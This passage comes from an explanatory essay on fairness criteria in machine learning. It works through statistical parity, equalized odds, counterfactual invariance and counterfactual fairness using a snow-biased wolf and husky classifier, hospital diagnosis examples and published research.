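| Setting | Wolves in snow | Dogs in snow | Snow rule correct | Anatomy rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Snow balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Snow reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% |

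In the reversed setting the snow rule does much worse than guessing, because it is wrong about every animal with the now typical background. A less extreme change can also make the rule a bad choice. Its accuracy equals the share of photographs that show a wolf in snow or a dog on bare ground, so it loses its advantage once that share falls from 90 per cent to below 85.

When both cues are available, the best rule for the training data again follows snow, the stronger cue, whenever the two disagree. Among the photographs with snow, the anatomy cue indicates a dog for an average of 15 per cent of the 450 wolves, or 67.5, and 85 per cent of the 50 dogs, or 42.5. The animal is a wolf in 67.5 of these 110 cases, about 61 per cent, so predicting "wolf" gives the fewest errors. On bare ground, when the anatomy cue indicates a wolf, the numbers are reversed and the best prediction is "dog". The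 best rule therefore makes the same predictions as the snow rule.

The anatomy cue affects only how confident the classifier is. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training data, it gives "wolf" a probability of 98 per cent when snow and anatomy both indicate a wolf, and 61 per cent when only snow does. The 61 per cent figure is badly wrong once snow is equally common among wolves and dogs, because snow then carries no information and an animal whose anatomy cue indicates a dog has only a 15 per cent chance of being a wolf.

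More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the classifier's answers are already the best for the training distribution. A better view of the animals would make the anatomy cue more reliable, and if that cue were right more than 90 per cent of the time, the rule with the fewest errors would follow it whenever it disagreed with the snow.

Whether the model fits these numbers depends on what counts as X*. Suppose first that X* is the anatomy cue. X* ⊥ S | Y holds by construction, because the cue is right 85 per cent of the time for each species against either background. Y ⊥ S | X* fails, because the share of wolves among animals with a wolf-like cue varies with the background. It is 85 per cent overall, but 98 per cent in snow (382.5 out of 390) and 39 per cent on bare ground (42.5 out of 110). The ratios from the derivation don't match either. Wolves are 1.8 times as common in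 snow as overall, while wolf-like cues are only 1.56 times as common. They couldn't match, since both species sometimes produce each reading of the cue.

Suppose instead that X* is the animal's complete anatomy, and the cue is an imperfect measurement of it, degraded by blur, distance or an awkward pose. This is the more natural interpretation of the model. The complete anatomy determines the species, so Y ⊥ S | X* holds, and X* ⊥ S | Y can hold as well. But the classifier has only the imperfect cue, so it can still reduce its training errors by using the snow.

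A classifier that could read the complete anatomy would make no errors, so using the snow as well wouldn't improve it. Training might still lead it to rely on the snow if the snow fitted every example equally well, as location did for the stars and moons. But only 90 per cent of the wolves have snow behind them, so snow alone wouldn't fit every example, and minimising errors would favour anatomy.

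Most people would want the anatomy rule, yet its predictions are correlated with snow. In the training photographs, it labels 78 per cent of the animals in snow and 22 per cent of the others as wolves, because most of the animals in snow are wolves. This difference violates statistical parity, but the rule satisfies equalized odds because its error rate within each species is the same against both backgrounds.

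## Which independence condition should a fair prediction satisfy?

Del Barrio and colleagues recommend statistical parity (Ŷ ⊥ S) for the model with hidden fair attributes X*, and equalized odds (Ŷ ⊥ S | Y) for a different model with biased labels. Yet the conditions they set for the X* model imply equalized odds. In the wolf and husky example, equalized odds is usually the better choice, but this depends on how snow and species became associated. Parity suits a narrower set of cases, in which the fair attributes are independent of S.

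### What the model's own conditions imply

Take any prediction made from the fair attributes alone, Ŷ = g(X*). Add up the probabilities of all the anatomies x* for which g gives the answer ŷ:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, S = s) = Σ P(X* = x* | Y = y, S = s)

= Σ P(X* = x* | Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y).

The step from the first line to the second uses the condition X* ⊥ S | Y, and the result is equalized odds. Equalized odds still holds if blur or other random error affects the anatomy in the classifier's input, as long as that error is unrelated to the background.

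The model's other condition, Y ⊥ S | X*, leads to calibration. Suppose a classifier reports the probability R that an animal with a given anatomy is a wolf. Of the animals given a probability of 70 per cent, 70 per cent are then wolves, both in snow and on bare ground, so Y ⊥ S | R. Neither condition implies parity.

As the exam example illustrated, a useful prediction of a yes-or-no label can't satisfy both parity and equalized odds if the label depends on S. Del Barrio and colleagues derive this from an identity that holds under equalized odds:

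P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × [P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)].

Parity makes the left side zero, so either the label is independent of S, or the prediction is independent of the label and therefore useless.

They state the same result for labels of any kind, but it fails with three. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" for 80 per cent of wolves, 50 per cent of huskies and 20 per cent of poodles, whatever the background. In snow, 10 per cent of the animals are wolves, 80 per cent huskies and 10 per cent poodles. On bare ground the shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent. The classifier answers "wolf" half the time in both places, so it satisfies both criteria, although the breed depends on the background and the prediction depends on the breed. (The proof in the review's appendix starts from Ŷ ⊥ Y | S, which isn't equalized odds.)

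Del Barrio and colleagues recommend parity but don't derive that recommendation. It fits the three-arrow graph S → X ← X* → Y, where X* is independent of S, so every prediction from X* satisfies parity. But such a prediction also satisfies equalized odds, and snow doesn't predict the species in that graph. When snow does predict the species, their recommendation conflicts with their conditions.

### What parity would cost in the 1,000 photographs

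In the earlier example, wolves made up 450 of the 500 animals in snow and 50 of the 500 on bare ground. The anatomy rule satisfied equalized odds but not parity. It labelled 78 per cent of the animals in snow as wolves and 22 per cent of those on bare ground, which matches the parity gap of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 from the formula above.

A classifier that recognised every animal perfectly would have a larger gap, 90 per cent against 10. Suppose a developer requires it to satisfy parity, so that it answers "wolf" for the same share q of the pictures against each background. Since 90 per cent of the animals in snow are wolves, at least |0.9 − q| of its answers there must be wrong. On bare ground the figure is at least |q − 0.1|. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8 whatever the value of q, and each background supplies half the photographs, so the overall error rate is at least 40 per cent.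 Even perfect recognition can't get more than 60 per cent right under parity. (A classifier that has only the 85 per cent anatomy cue and the background can reach 58 per cent, so better recognition would hardly help.)

Low accuracy on the training photographs isn't a decisive objection to parity by itself, because those photographs contain the association that the developer wants to ignore. But parity also lowers accuracy once the association has gone. With q at 50 per cent, the perfect recogniser has to label 200 of the 450 wolves in snow as dogs, and 200 of the 450 dogs on bare ground as wolves. If it keeps making errors at those rates when snow is equally common behind both species, it gets 78 per cent right, compared with 100 per cent without the parity requirement.

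The classifier can make those errors only by using the background. A prediction from anatomy alone satisfies equalized odds here, so by the formula it can satisfy parity only if it is no better than chance. Any better-than-chance classifier that satisfies parity must therefore treat a wolf in snow differently from the same wolf on bare ground.

Parity also depends on the dataset in a way that equalized odds does not. The anatomy rule violates parity in the training photographs, satisfies it when snow is balanced, and violates it in the other direction when snow is reversed. It satisfies equalized odds in all three datasets.

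### Counterfactual invariance

Parity and equalized odds describe groups of photographs. What the developer wants concerns each photograph: replacing the snow with grass shouldn't change the answer. Veitch and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let X(s) be the features that an example would have had if S had been s and everything not caused by S had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if

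f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′,

except perhaps on a set of examples with probability zero. Their starting point was the stress test, in which a developer makes an irrelevant change to an input, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks that the output stays the same.

To work out what invariance implies, they split X into parts according to causes and effects, without needing to know what each part means:

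- One part is unaffected by S. In a photograph this could be the shape of the animal's muzzle.
- Another part responds to S but has no causal connection with Y, such as white ground.
- The remaining part has a causal connection with both. Paw prints are an example, because their shape depends on the animal and they show up only in snow.

A predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the unaffected part, which can be empty. In the earlier brightness example, a dog picture had brightness 0 or 1 and a wolf picture 1 or 2, depending on the snow. An invariant rule must give the same answer for 0 and 1, since only the snow separates them for a dog, and the same answer for 1 and 2, since only the snow separates them for a wolf, so it must give every picture the same answer.

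*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that, for almost all causal models in which every variable is discrete, an invariant function can use only variables that are not downstream of S. Exceptions require the function to cancel the effect of S exactly. For example, if snow added 2 to the brightness, so that dogs gave 0 or 2 and wolves 1 or 3, a rule that checked whether the number was odd would be both invariant and always right. But a little randomness in how much light the snow reflects would break this rule.

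### How the causal structure selects the condition

Nobody can photograph the same moment with and without snow, so a developer usually can't check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that invariant predictors must satisfy in ordinary data. Their Theorem 3.2 covers three cases, and the condition in each follows from applying the path rule to the unaffected part of X.

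**The label causes the features.** A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, and an animal's species shapes its anatomy. The graph is

muzzle shape ← species ··· snow

where the dotted line stands for confounding, selection or both. Every open path between the muzzle and the snow runs through the species, and holding the species fixed blocks it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies equalized odds.

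**The features cause the label, and a third variable confounds S with the label.** In the online shop, readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it, and product type influences both tone and votes:

detail → helpful votes ← product type → tone

Here the votes are a common effect of a review's detail and its tone, so they block the path between the two. The detail is therefore independent of the tone, and an invariant predictor satisfies parity. Equalized odds generally fails because holding the votes fixed opens the path.

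**The features cause the label, and selection links S with the label.** Suppose the shop's dataset includes reviews according to their votes and tone:

detail → helpful votes → included in the dataset ← tone

The data contain only reviews that were included, and conditioning on inclusion, a common effect, opens the path. Holding the votes fixed closes it again, which gives equalized odds. This case also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once the unaffected part of X and S are known, the rest of X does not help predict Y. This assumption would fail, for example, if enthusiastic reviewers wrote longer reviews that readers found more helpful. Tone would then be a cause of the votes, and holding the votes fixed would link tone with detail.

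In the shop example, parity can hold while equalized odds fails. Of the 1,000 reviews, 600 were positive and 400 negative, and readers found 400 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones helpful. Suppose that half the reviews of each product type and tone are detailed, and that detail raises the share readers find helpful from 70 to 90 per cent for books and from 30 to 50 per cent for clothing. A rule that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review ignores tone. It satisfies parity because it predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones. Among the reviews that readers found helpful, however, it correctly predicts 230 of the 400 positive ones (57.5 per cent) and 120 of the 200 negative ones (60 per cent). To make those percentages equal, the rule would have to depend on tone.

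Baer and colleagues object to equalized odds on similar grounds. In their model of lending, the interest rate on a loan is unrelated to the applicant's race but affects whether the applicant repays. A prediction based only on the interest rate satisfies parity but violates equalized odds, because repayment is a common effect of the interest rate and of a credit rating that depends on race. They argue that most prediction problems have this structure, since people usually predict outcomes from things that happened earlier. Recognising an animal in a photograph is different, because the animal's species was fixed before the photograph was taken.

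### Why satisfying the condition isn't enough

An invariant predictor must satisfy the condition for its causal structure, but a predictor that satisfies the condition can still depend heavily on S. For example, a classifier might answer "wolf" for animals facing left in snow or right on bare ground, and "dog" for the rest. If half the animals of each species face left against each background, it answers "wolf" for half of each species against each background. It therefore satisfies both parity and equalized odds exactly, but changing the background would reverse every answer.

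Veitch and colleagues explain the gap by noting that their conditions concern distributions, while invariance concerns individual examples. They add that S can influence a prediction without any dependence appearing in the data, for instance if some values of S never occur in training or if the graph omits a common cause of S and X. Fawkes and Evans use a coin-flip example with the same logic as the left-facing animals, and prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees a minimum share of predictions that would stay the same if S changed.

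High accuracy on both backgrounds can show that most individual predictions would stay the same if the background changed, which independence alone cannot show. Suppose a classifier is right about 85 per cent of wolves in snow and 85 per cent of wolves on bare ground, and chance determines which wolves stand in snow. If every wolf could appear against both backgrounds, about 15 per cent would be misclassified in snow and about 15 per cent on bare ground, so at least about 70 per cent would be classified correctly on both. For the classifier that relies on which way the animal faces, this minimum is zero, because it is right only half the time.

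Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove a more favourable result in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. In certain causal structures, a predictor is counterfactually fair (invariant to a protected attribute) if and only if it satisfies the matching condition. Their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, never because influences cancel. The left-facing classifier violates that assumption. Faithfulness is plausible for processes that nobody designed to produce independence, but harder to defend for a classifier whose training rewards independence from S, because the training may produce the cancellation that the assumption excludes.

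The condition can also be uninformative if the data vary too little. In the original wolf and husky experiment, snow and species coincided exactly, so every classifier satisfied equalized odds on the 20 training photographs, including one that used only the snow. Parity would not have helped, because a prediction independent of the snow would also have been independent of the species. To make equalized odds informative, a developer would have needed some photographs of wolves without snow or huskies with it.

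Labelling errors cause the opposite problem by making a sound classifier look biased. Suppose annotators mislabel 2 per cent of the 1,000 animals at random. In snow, 442 animals carry the label "wolf", and all but one are wolves. On bare ground, 58 carry that label, and 9 are dogs. Among the animals labelled "wolf", the anatomy rule classifies 85 per cent of those in snow as wolves but only 74 per cent of those on bare ground, even though it ignores the background.

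### What invariance guarantees after a shift

Invariance is useful for prediction because it can carry over to places where the association between S and Y is different. Veitch and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.2 for what they call causally compatible distributions. These share the same causal graph and the same overall frequency of each label, but the confounder may be distributed differently or the selection may follow another rule. The theorem states that the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training is also the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in the new setting. It applies to squared error and cross-entropy, two common loss functions, if any of the following holds:

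1. The label causes the features.
2. The features cause the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The features cause the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the unaffected part and the confounder have separate effects on the label that simply add up.

The photographs illustrate the first case. In the training set, an animal with a wolf-like anatomy cue has an 85 per cent chance of being a wolf, and the chance is the same when snow is balanced or reversed. A classifier that learned this probability from biased photographs can keep using it as long as the proportion of wolves stays the same. If only 10 per cent of the animals were wolves, an animal with a wolf-like cue would have just a 39 per cent chance of being a wolf, even if no photograph contained snow.

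The shop example shows why the third case requires the effects to be additive. In the pooled training reviews, readers found 70 per cent of the detailed reviews and 50 per cent of the brief ones helpful. Suppose the shop switches to selling only toys, and readers find 60 per cent of toy reviews helpful, the same overall share as before. If detail again adds 20 points, the shares for toys are also 70 and 50 per cent, and the old predictions remain correct. If detail makes no difference to buyers of toys, both shares are 60 per cent and the old predictions are wrong, which the developer could not have foreseen from the book and clothing reviews.

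The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, and a predictor that isn't invariant may do better everywhere. Suppose wolves leave recognisable paw prints in snow and dogs leave none. The prints always indicate a wolf, but an invariant predictor cannot use them because they would disappear if the snow did. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case, a feature that is present only when both Y and S equal 1, to show that invariance can discard reliable information.

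Their Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case loss across all compatible settings, provided that the association is purely spurious and every value of S in the data occurs with more than one label. This is because a rule that gains accuracy from snow when most animals photographed in snow are wolves loses accuracy when most of them are dogs, as the snow rule did.

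### Which condition fits the wolves?

If somebody picked the photographs by species and background, a fair prediction should satisfy equalized odds whichever way the arrow between anatomy and label runs. If Y is the animal's species, which shapes its anatomy, Theorem 3.2 gives equalized odds whatever the source of the association. If Y is instead what an annotator wrote down after looking at the anatomy, as in the X* model, selection still gives equalized odds, as long as the snow didn't influence the annotator.

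With a habitat that influences both species and background, the direction matters. If species shapes anatomy, the graph is

anatomy ← species ← habitat → snow

and holding the species fixed separates anatomy from snow, so equalized odds is right. If anatomy causes the label, applying the theorem mechanically gives a different graph and a different answer:

anatomy → label ← habitat → snow

Anatomy is now independent of snow, and parity is the right condition. But this graph describes an odd situation, in which the habitat influences what the annotator writes but not which animals live there, so it doesn't describe a region that has more wolves. It could happen if animals looked the same in both regions and annotators, knowing where each picture came from, wrote "wolf" more readily for the snowy one.

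This graph is also the best case for del Barrio and colleagues' recommendation of parity, because it combines their arrow from X* to Y with a label that depends on S. But both of their conditions fail in it. The habitat links snow to the label even when the anatomy is known, so Y ⊥ S | X* fails. Holding the label fixed links anatomy to the habitat, and through it to the snow, so X* ⊥ S | Y fails too.

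A more realistic graph has the habitat influencing the anatomy, which then determines the label:

label ← anatomy ← habitat → snow

Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that when the features cause the label, only selection can make the unaffected part of X depend on S. Veitch and colleagues call this restriction the main limitation of their paper, and warn that their method would discard more information than necessary if a common cause linked that part of X to S. Their own shop example may have this problem, since the text of a review usually reveals whether the product is a book.

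If the habitat is recorded, the appropriate condition is parity within each habitat, Ŷ ⊥ S | habitat. Suppose 500 photographs come from a northern region, where 90 per cent of the animals are wolves and 90 per cent of the pictures contain snow, and 500 come from a southern region, where both figures are 10 per cent. Within each region, snow and species are unrelated. The anatomy rule labels 78 per cent of the northern pictures and 22 per cent of the southern ones "wolf", whether or not they contain snow. In the pooled data, it labels 72 per cent of the pictures with snow and 28 per cent of those without snow "wolf", which violates parity. If northern wolves were paler than southern ones, parity within each region would still hold, but equalized odds in the pooled data might fail.

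| What links the snow with the label | Condition that a prediction from anatomy satisfies |
|---|---|
| Nothing: snow only distorts the picture | Parity and equalized odds |
| A collector selects by label and background | Equalized odds |
| Habitat influences species, and species shapes anatomy | Equalized odds |
| Habitat influences the annotator but not the animals | Parity |
| Habitat influences anatomy, and anatomy determines the label | Parity within each habitat |

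Parity is therefore the right condition when the fair attributes have the same distribution for every value of S. This holds when S only distorts the features, or when something other than the fair attributes connects S with the label. Baer and colleagues give an example in which parity does not reduce accuracy. A credit rating mixes an applicant's real risk of default, which is unrelated to race, with a racial bias in the rating. Removing the part that depends on race leaves everything that predicts repayment. When the fair attributes do differ with S, imposing parity is a decision to change the outcome, and it needs a reason other than removing a distortion.

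In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) study the same basic graph as the X* model, with hidden causal features in place of X*. They too find that confounding between S and the label calls for parity, while selection calls for equalized odds. Equalized odds is also the right condition when the label influences S directly, as when a dermatologist draws a scale beside a lesion already diagnosed as malignant. They prove that no single independence condition works for every kind of link, so any training method that always imposes the same one will fail on some dataset.

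A developer can sometimes tell from the data which kind of link is present. Kaur and colleagues show that a series of independence tests can distinguish selection, confounding and a direct influence of the label on S if the photographs come from several sources, the fair attributes have the same distribution in every source, and the developer has recorded every relevant nuisance variable. When the sources also differ in the fair attributes, as when more women attend one hospital than another, no test on the observed data can distinguish the three in general, so someone who knows how the photographs were gathered has to decide.

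## What changes when the variable is a protected attribute and the labels may be biased?

So far the label has been correct apart from random errors, because an expert can check whether an animal is a wolf. Labels about people are often less reliable, and can be wrong more often for one group than for another. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its data show only whom the police arrested again. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) gives re-arrest as an example of a proxy label that may be biased. When labels are biased, a classifier can score better on equalized odds by copying the bias. Enforcing statistical parity can correct the bias, but only if the groups are alike in what the label is supposed to record.

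### A biased version of the right answer

Del Barrio and colleagues have a second model for such cases. Each person has a fair score Y*, which nobody observes, and customary practice distorts it into the recorded decision Y. They state two conditions for the model,

X ⊥ S | Y and Y* ⊥ S | Y,

and recommend equalized odds for it.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 400 in each group have a certain disease. The doctors record all 400 cases in group S = 0 but only 300 in group S = 1. We can compare a classifier that detects every case with one that copies the doctors' records.

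| | Detects every case | Copies the records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, S = 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictions, S = 1 | 40% | 30% |
| False positives according to the records, S = 0 | 0 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| False positives according to the records, S = 1 | 100 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
| Sick patients missed | 0 | 100 |

The copying classifier satisfies equalized odds because its predictions match the records in both groups. The accurate classifier violates it because it identifies 100 undiagnosed patients as ill who are recorded as healthy. Statistical parity correctly ranks the accurate classifier higher in this hospital.

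Equalized odds would also give the right verdict if somebody could measure it against Y*, since the copying classifier finds 100 per cent of the cases in one group and 75 per cent in the other. Y could stand in for Y* under the condition Y* ⊥ S | Y, which means that a recorded label has the same meaning in both groups. If this condition holds for a yes-or-no label that is informative about Y*, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the doctors' errors, then error rates are equal against Y if and only if they are equal against Y*. The condition fails in the hospital, because a patient recorded as healthy is certainly healthy if S = 0 but has a one in seven chance of being ill if S = 1.

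The same failure would normally occur with other numbers, because the records depend on both illness and group. The graph therefore contains Y* → Y ← S, and holding a common effect fixed normally links its causes. The condition also has the same form as equalized odds, with Y* in place of Ŷ, so the earlier identity for the gap between groups applies here too when the target is yes-or-no. If the recorded rates differ between groups, and the records are at all informative about the truth, the identity implies that the true rates must differ. The condition therefore can't hold in the hospital's situation, where the groups are equally ill and only the records differ.

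The condition X ⊥ S | Y has a different problem. It makes every prediction computed from X satisfy equalized odds, by the same algebra as for the X* model. Even a prediction that reproduces the biased decisions as closely as X allows satisfies it, so equalized odds can't be used to rule out any prediction computed from X.

Anthis and Veitch recommend parity for biased labels. In their example, race affects whether the police and courts record a crime but not whether a person commits one. A feature that race doesn't influence is then connected to race only through the recorded label:

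feature → crime → recorded crime ← race

As in the online shop, the common effect blocks this path, so a prediction from such features satisfies parity.

### Inferring the hidden decision

Choi and colleagues try to recover Y* from the data. Their model assumes that Y* is independent of S, that the recorded label Y depends on both Y* and S, and that Y is independent of X given Y* and S. A learning algorithm then estimates how the bias works and predicts Y* for new people.

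The assumption about X, that the bias depends only on the group and the true answer, is necessary because Y* is hidden. Without it, the model could fit any data on S, X and Y whatever values it assigned to Y*, and the Y* it learned might be unrelated to anything about the person. The assumption would fail in the hospital if the doctors mostly missed mild cases in the group S = 1 and X showed how severe each case was.

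A simpler way to get parity is to force the recorded label to be independent of S. Choi and colleagues show that their model always fits the data at least as well as this approach, because it can set Y* equal to Y, and that it fits better whenever the recorded labels violate parity. Fit matters because a fairness guarantee applies to the population as the model describes it. In their example, a classifier's average predicted probability is 65 per cent in one group and 52 per cent in the other. Under a model that wrongly assumes a feature is equally common in both groups, both averages come out at 55 per cent, so the classifier appears fair.

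On artificial data, made by adding bias to fair labels, the method recovered the fair labels with high accuracy. But those data were built to satisfy the assumption that Y* is independent of S. With real data, the researchers assume this independence. Suppose the hospital's doctors had made no mistakes, and only 300 patients with S = 1 were ill. The model would still attribute the gap in the records to bias, so its predictions would be wrong.

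### Three ways for groups to differ

Whether a gap in the records is an error depends on how it arose. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) classify the ways such a gap can arise for medical images. They divide an image into features that the disease causes, here written X_D, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_S. In a picture of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_S the colour of the surrounding skin. The patient's actual condition is Y*, and the label Y may be a noisy version of it.

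Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call a dataset unbiased if

Y ⊥ X_S | X_D,

so that the group features don't help to predict the label once one knows the disease features. Random labelling errors are compatible with this definition if they are equally common in both groups. A path from S to X_D, Y* or Y can violate it, and Jones and colleagues give an acceptable and an unacceptable medical example of each.

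| What differs between groups | Acceptable example | Unacceptable example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: the same disease looks different | Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because of breast density | Referral rules vary by region, so patients get ultrasound scans at different stages of disease |
| Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common skin disease appears in each racial group |
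| Annotation: the same condition gets different labels | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately in one language |

These differences need different remedies. If unequal access has distorted prevalence, developers can collect more data, rebalance the examples or remove information about the group. If labelling has differed, they may have to relabel the images by one consistent rule, and until then even their test results are unreliable. For an unacceptable difference in presentation, Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data. When the difference is acceptable, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and giving the classifier S as an input may even help. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive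 Tasks* that, in this case, removing group information the classifier would otherwise use must reduce accuracy if new patients resemble those in the training data.

The paper's title adapts the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The paper argues that every dataset has opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and a fairness metric that suits one model may be wrong for another. Every method and metric therefore relies on causal assumptions and on ethical ones about which influences to keep.

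Suppose the disease in the hospital example shows up as a shadow on an X-ray, and 400 patients in each group have one. The doctors diagnosed the disease in all 400 with S = 0 but in only 300 of the 400 with S = 1. They may have missed 100 cases, or they may have made no mistakes and the other 100 patients have a harmless scar that looks the same. A classifier should treat a shadow as disease in both groups if the doctors missed cases, but should give a patient with a shadow and S = 1 only a 75 per cent chance of having the disease if they didn't. The images, groups and labels are the same either way, so no calculation on this dataset can show which is true, but further tests on the 100 undiagnosed patients could.

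### When biased labels do harm

A classifier can learn a labelling bias against one group only to the extent that it can tell who belongs to that group. Jones and Glocker express this with the formula

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x),

where the sum is over the groups. If the image x reveals the group, the classifier can learn a separate rule for each. If it doesn't, the classifier has to average the rules.

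Suppose the two groups are equally large, and doctors miss a quarter of the cases in one of them. A classifier predicts disease whenever it estimates the chance to be above 50 per cent. If it can identify the group, its estimates for the under-diagnosed group are three quarters of the true chance, so it misses patients in that group whose true chance is between 50 and 67 per cent. If it can't, its estimates for both groups are seven eighths of the true chance, so it misses patients in both groups, but only those whose true chance is between 50 and 57 per cent.

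Jones and Glocker tested the idea on eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient characteristic. In each, they relabelled a random 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on data with the original labels.

They also used AUC to measure how easily a classifier could identify the group from the image. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in one collection of chest X-rays.

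Combinations with an AUC below 0.9 showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the under-diagnosed group fell more as the group became easier to identify. The other group was mostly unharmed, although it also lost accuracy in the combination with the highest AUC. Jones and Glocker suggest that the models in that combination had learned separate rules for men and women, so each rule was learned from fewer examples.

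The pattern fits the formula, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. All six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, from two collections, and all five below 0.9 were photographs of skin or retinas. The chest X-ray collections are also much larger, which makes a small loss easier to detect. A stronger test would use one set of images and vary how visible the group is in them. The 25 per cent errors were also random, whereas real doctors may overlook particular kinds of case.

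### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed judging predictions person by person. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This is the idea behind counterfactual invariance, applied to people. Let U stand for background factors that none of the observed variables cause. The definition then requires

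P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every prediction y and every alternative group s′, where the arrow in the subscript means "if S were set to". Checking it takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors U from their features and group.
2. Change the group from s to s′ in the causal model.
3. Recalculate everything that the group influences, including the prediction.

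One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that group. Suppose liking for red, X, equals aggressiveness plus 1 for members of the group. An insurer that also knows group membership, S, can subtract the 1 from members' X and price by aggressiveness. As in the brightness example, hiding S from the classifier makes the bias worse.

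Kusner and colleagues also tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. One fair model inferred each student's "knowledge", a hidden factor assumed to be independent of race and sex. Another used the part of each earlier score that race and sex didn't predict. The fair models' typical errors were 6 and 5 per cent larger, respectively, than those of a model that used every variable. But the researchers believed that the first-year grades were biased too, so a larger error against those grades needn't mean a worse prediction of ability. They used data simulated from their own causal model to test whether the ordinary models were counterfactually fair, so the test depends on that causal model being right.

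They acknowledge that no data can fully confirm such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. It can also be unclear what the counterfactual means. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask what it would take for him to be White. He or his parents might have been born to White parents, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Each version could give a different prediction. Kusner and colleagues reply that race is shorthand for many more specific things, some of which people can change, as when researchers randomise the names on job applications.

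### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. If the background factors are independent of the protected attribute S and a prediction is counterfactually fair, then averaging over the people in each group gives every group the same distribution of predictions, so the prediction satisfies demographic parity. For the converse, they take any prediction that satisfies parity and treat the prediction itself as the hidden background factor. A classifier that outputs this factor is counterfactually fair by construction.

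In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. Silva gives a counterexample, illustrated here with exam scores. Each student has two potential scores, one for each group they might have belonged to, and both follow a bell curve. A classifier outputs the distance of a student's actual score above or below their group's average, in units of that group's spread. These outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

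Suppose a student is one unit above her group's average. If she had belonged to the other group, we would expect her to be ρ units above that group's average, where ρ is the correlation between a student's potential scores in the two groups. The classifier is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1, but not if ρ is 0.5. Nobody can measure ρ, because each student has an actual score in only one group.

Rosenblatt and Witter concede that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their theorem is correct if they can choose the model afterwards, but then it shows only that one can invent a model in which a given prediction is fair.

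Also, counterfactual fairness implies parity only when the prediction uses nothing associated with S. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) finds that, in its causal graph, counterfactual fairness amounts to parity among people who have the same value of a hidden context variable, not parity overall.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap between individual and group fairness in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used an image editor to change visible signs of sex, such as facial hair, in photographs of celebrities, and had people discard the poor edits. A classifier then judged whether each person had blond hair. After it was trained to give the same answer before and after an edit, edits changed 2.5 per cent of its answers, down from 10.3 per cent. But its violation of equalized odds grew. Among people with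 the same hair colour, the largest gap between the sexes in how often it gave a particular answer rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

Their explanation is hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs but doesn't change when a beard is edited. A classifier can therefore rely on hair length and still pass the counterfactual test. In effect, their S is a person's visible sex characteristics. If S meant being a woman, including the social consequences, hair length would arguably be one of its effects, and the same classifier would fail.

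### Resolving variables and proxies

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form forbids every influence of S on the prediction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) lets people decide which influences are acceptable. Its main example is a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's.

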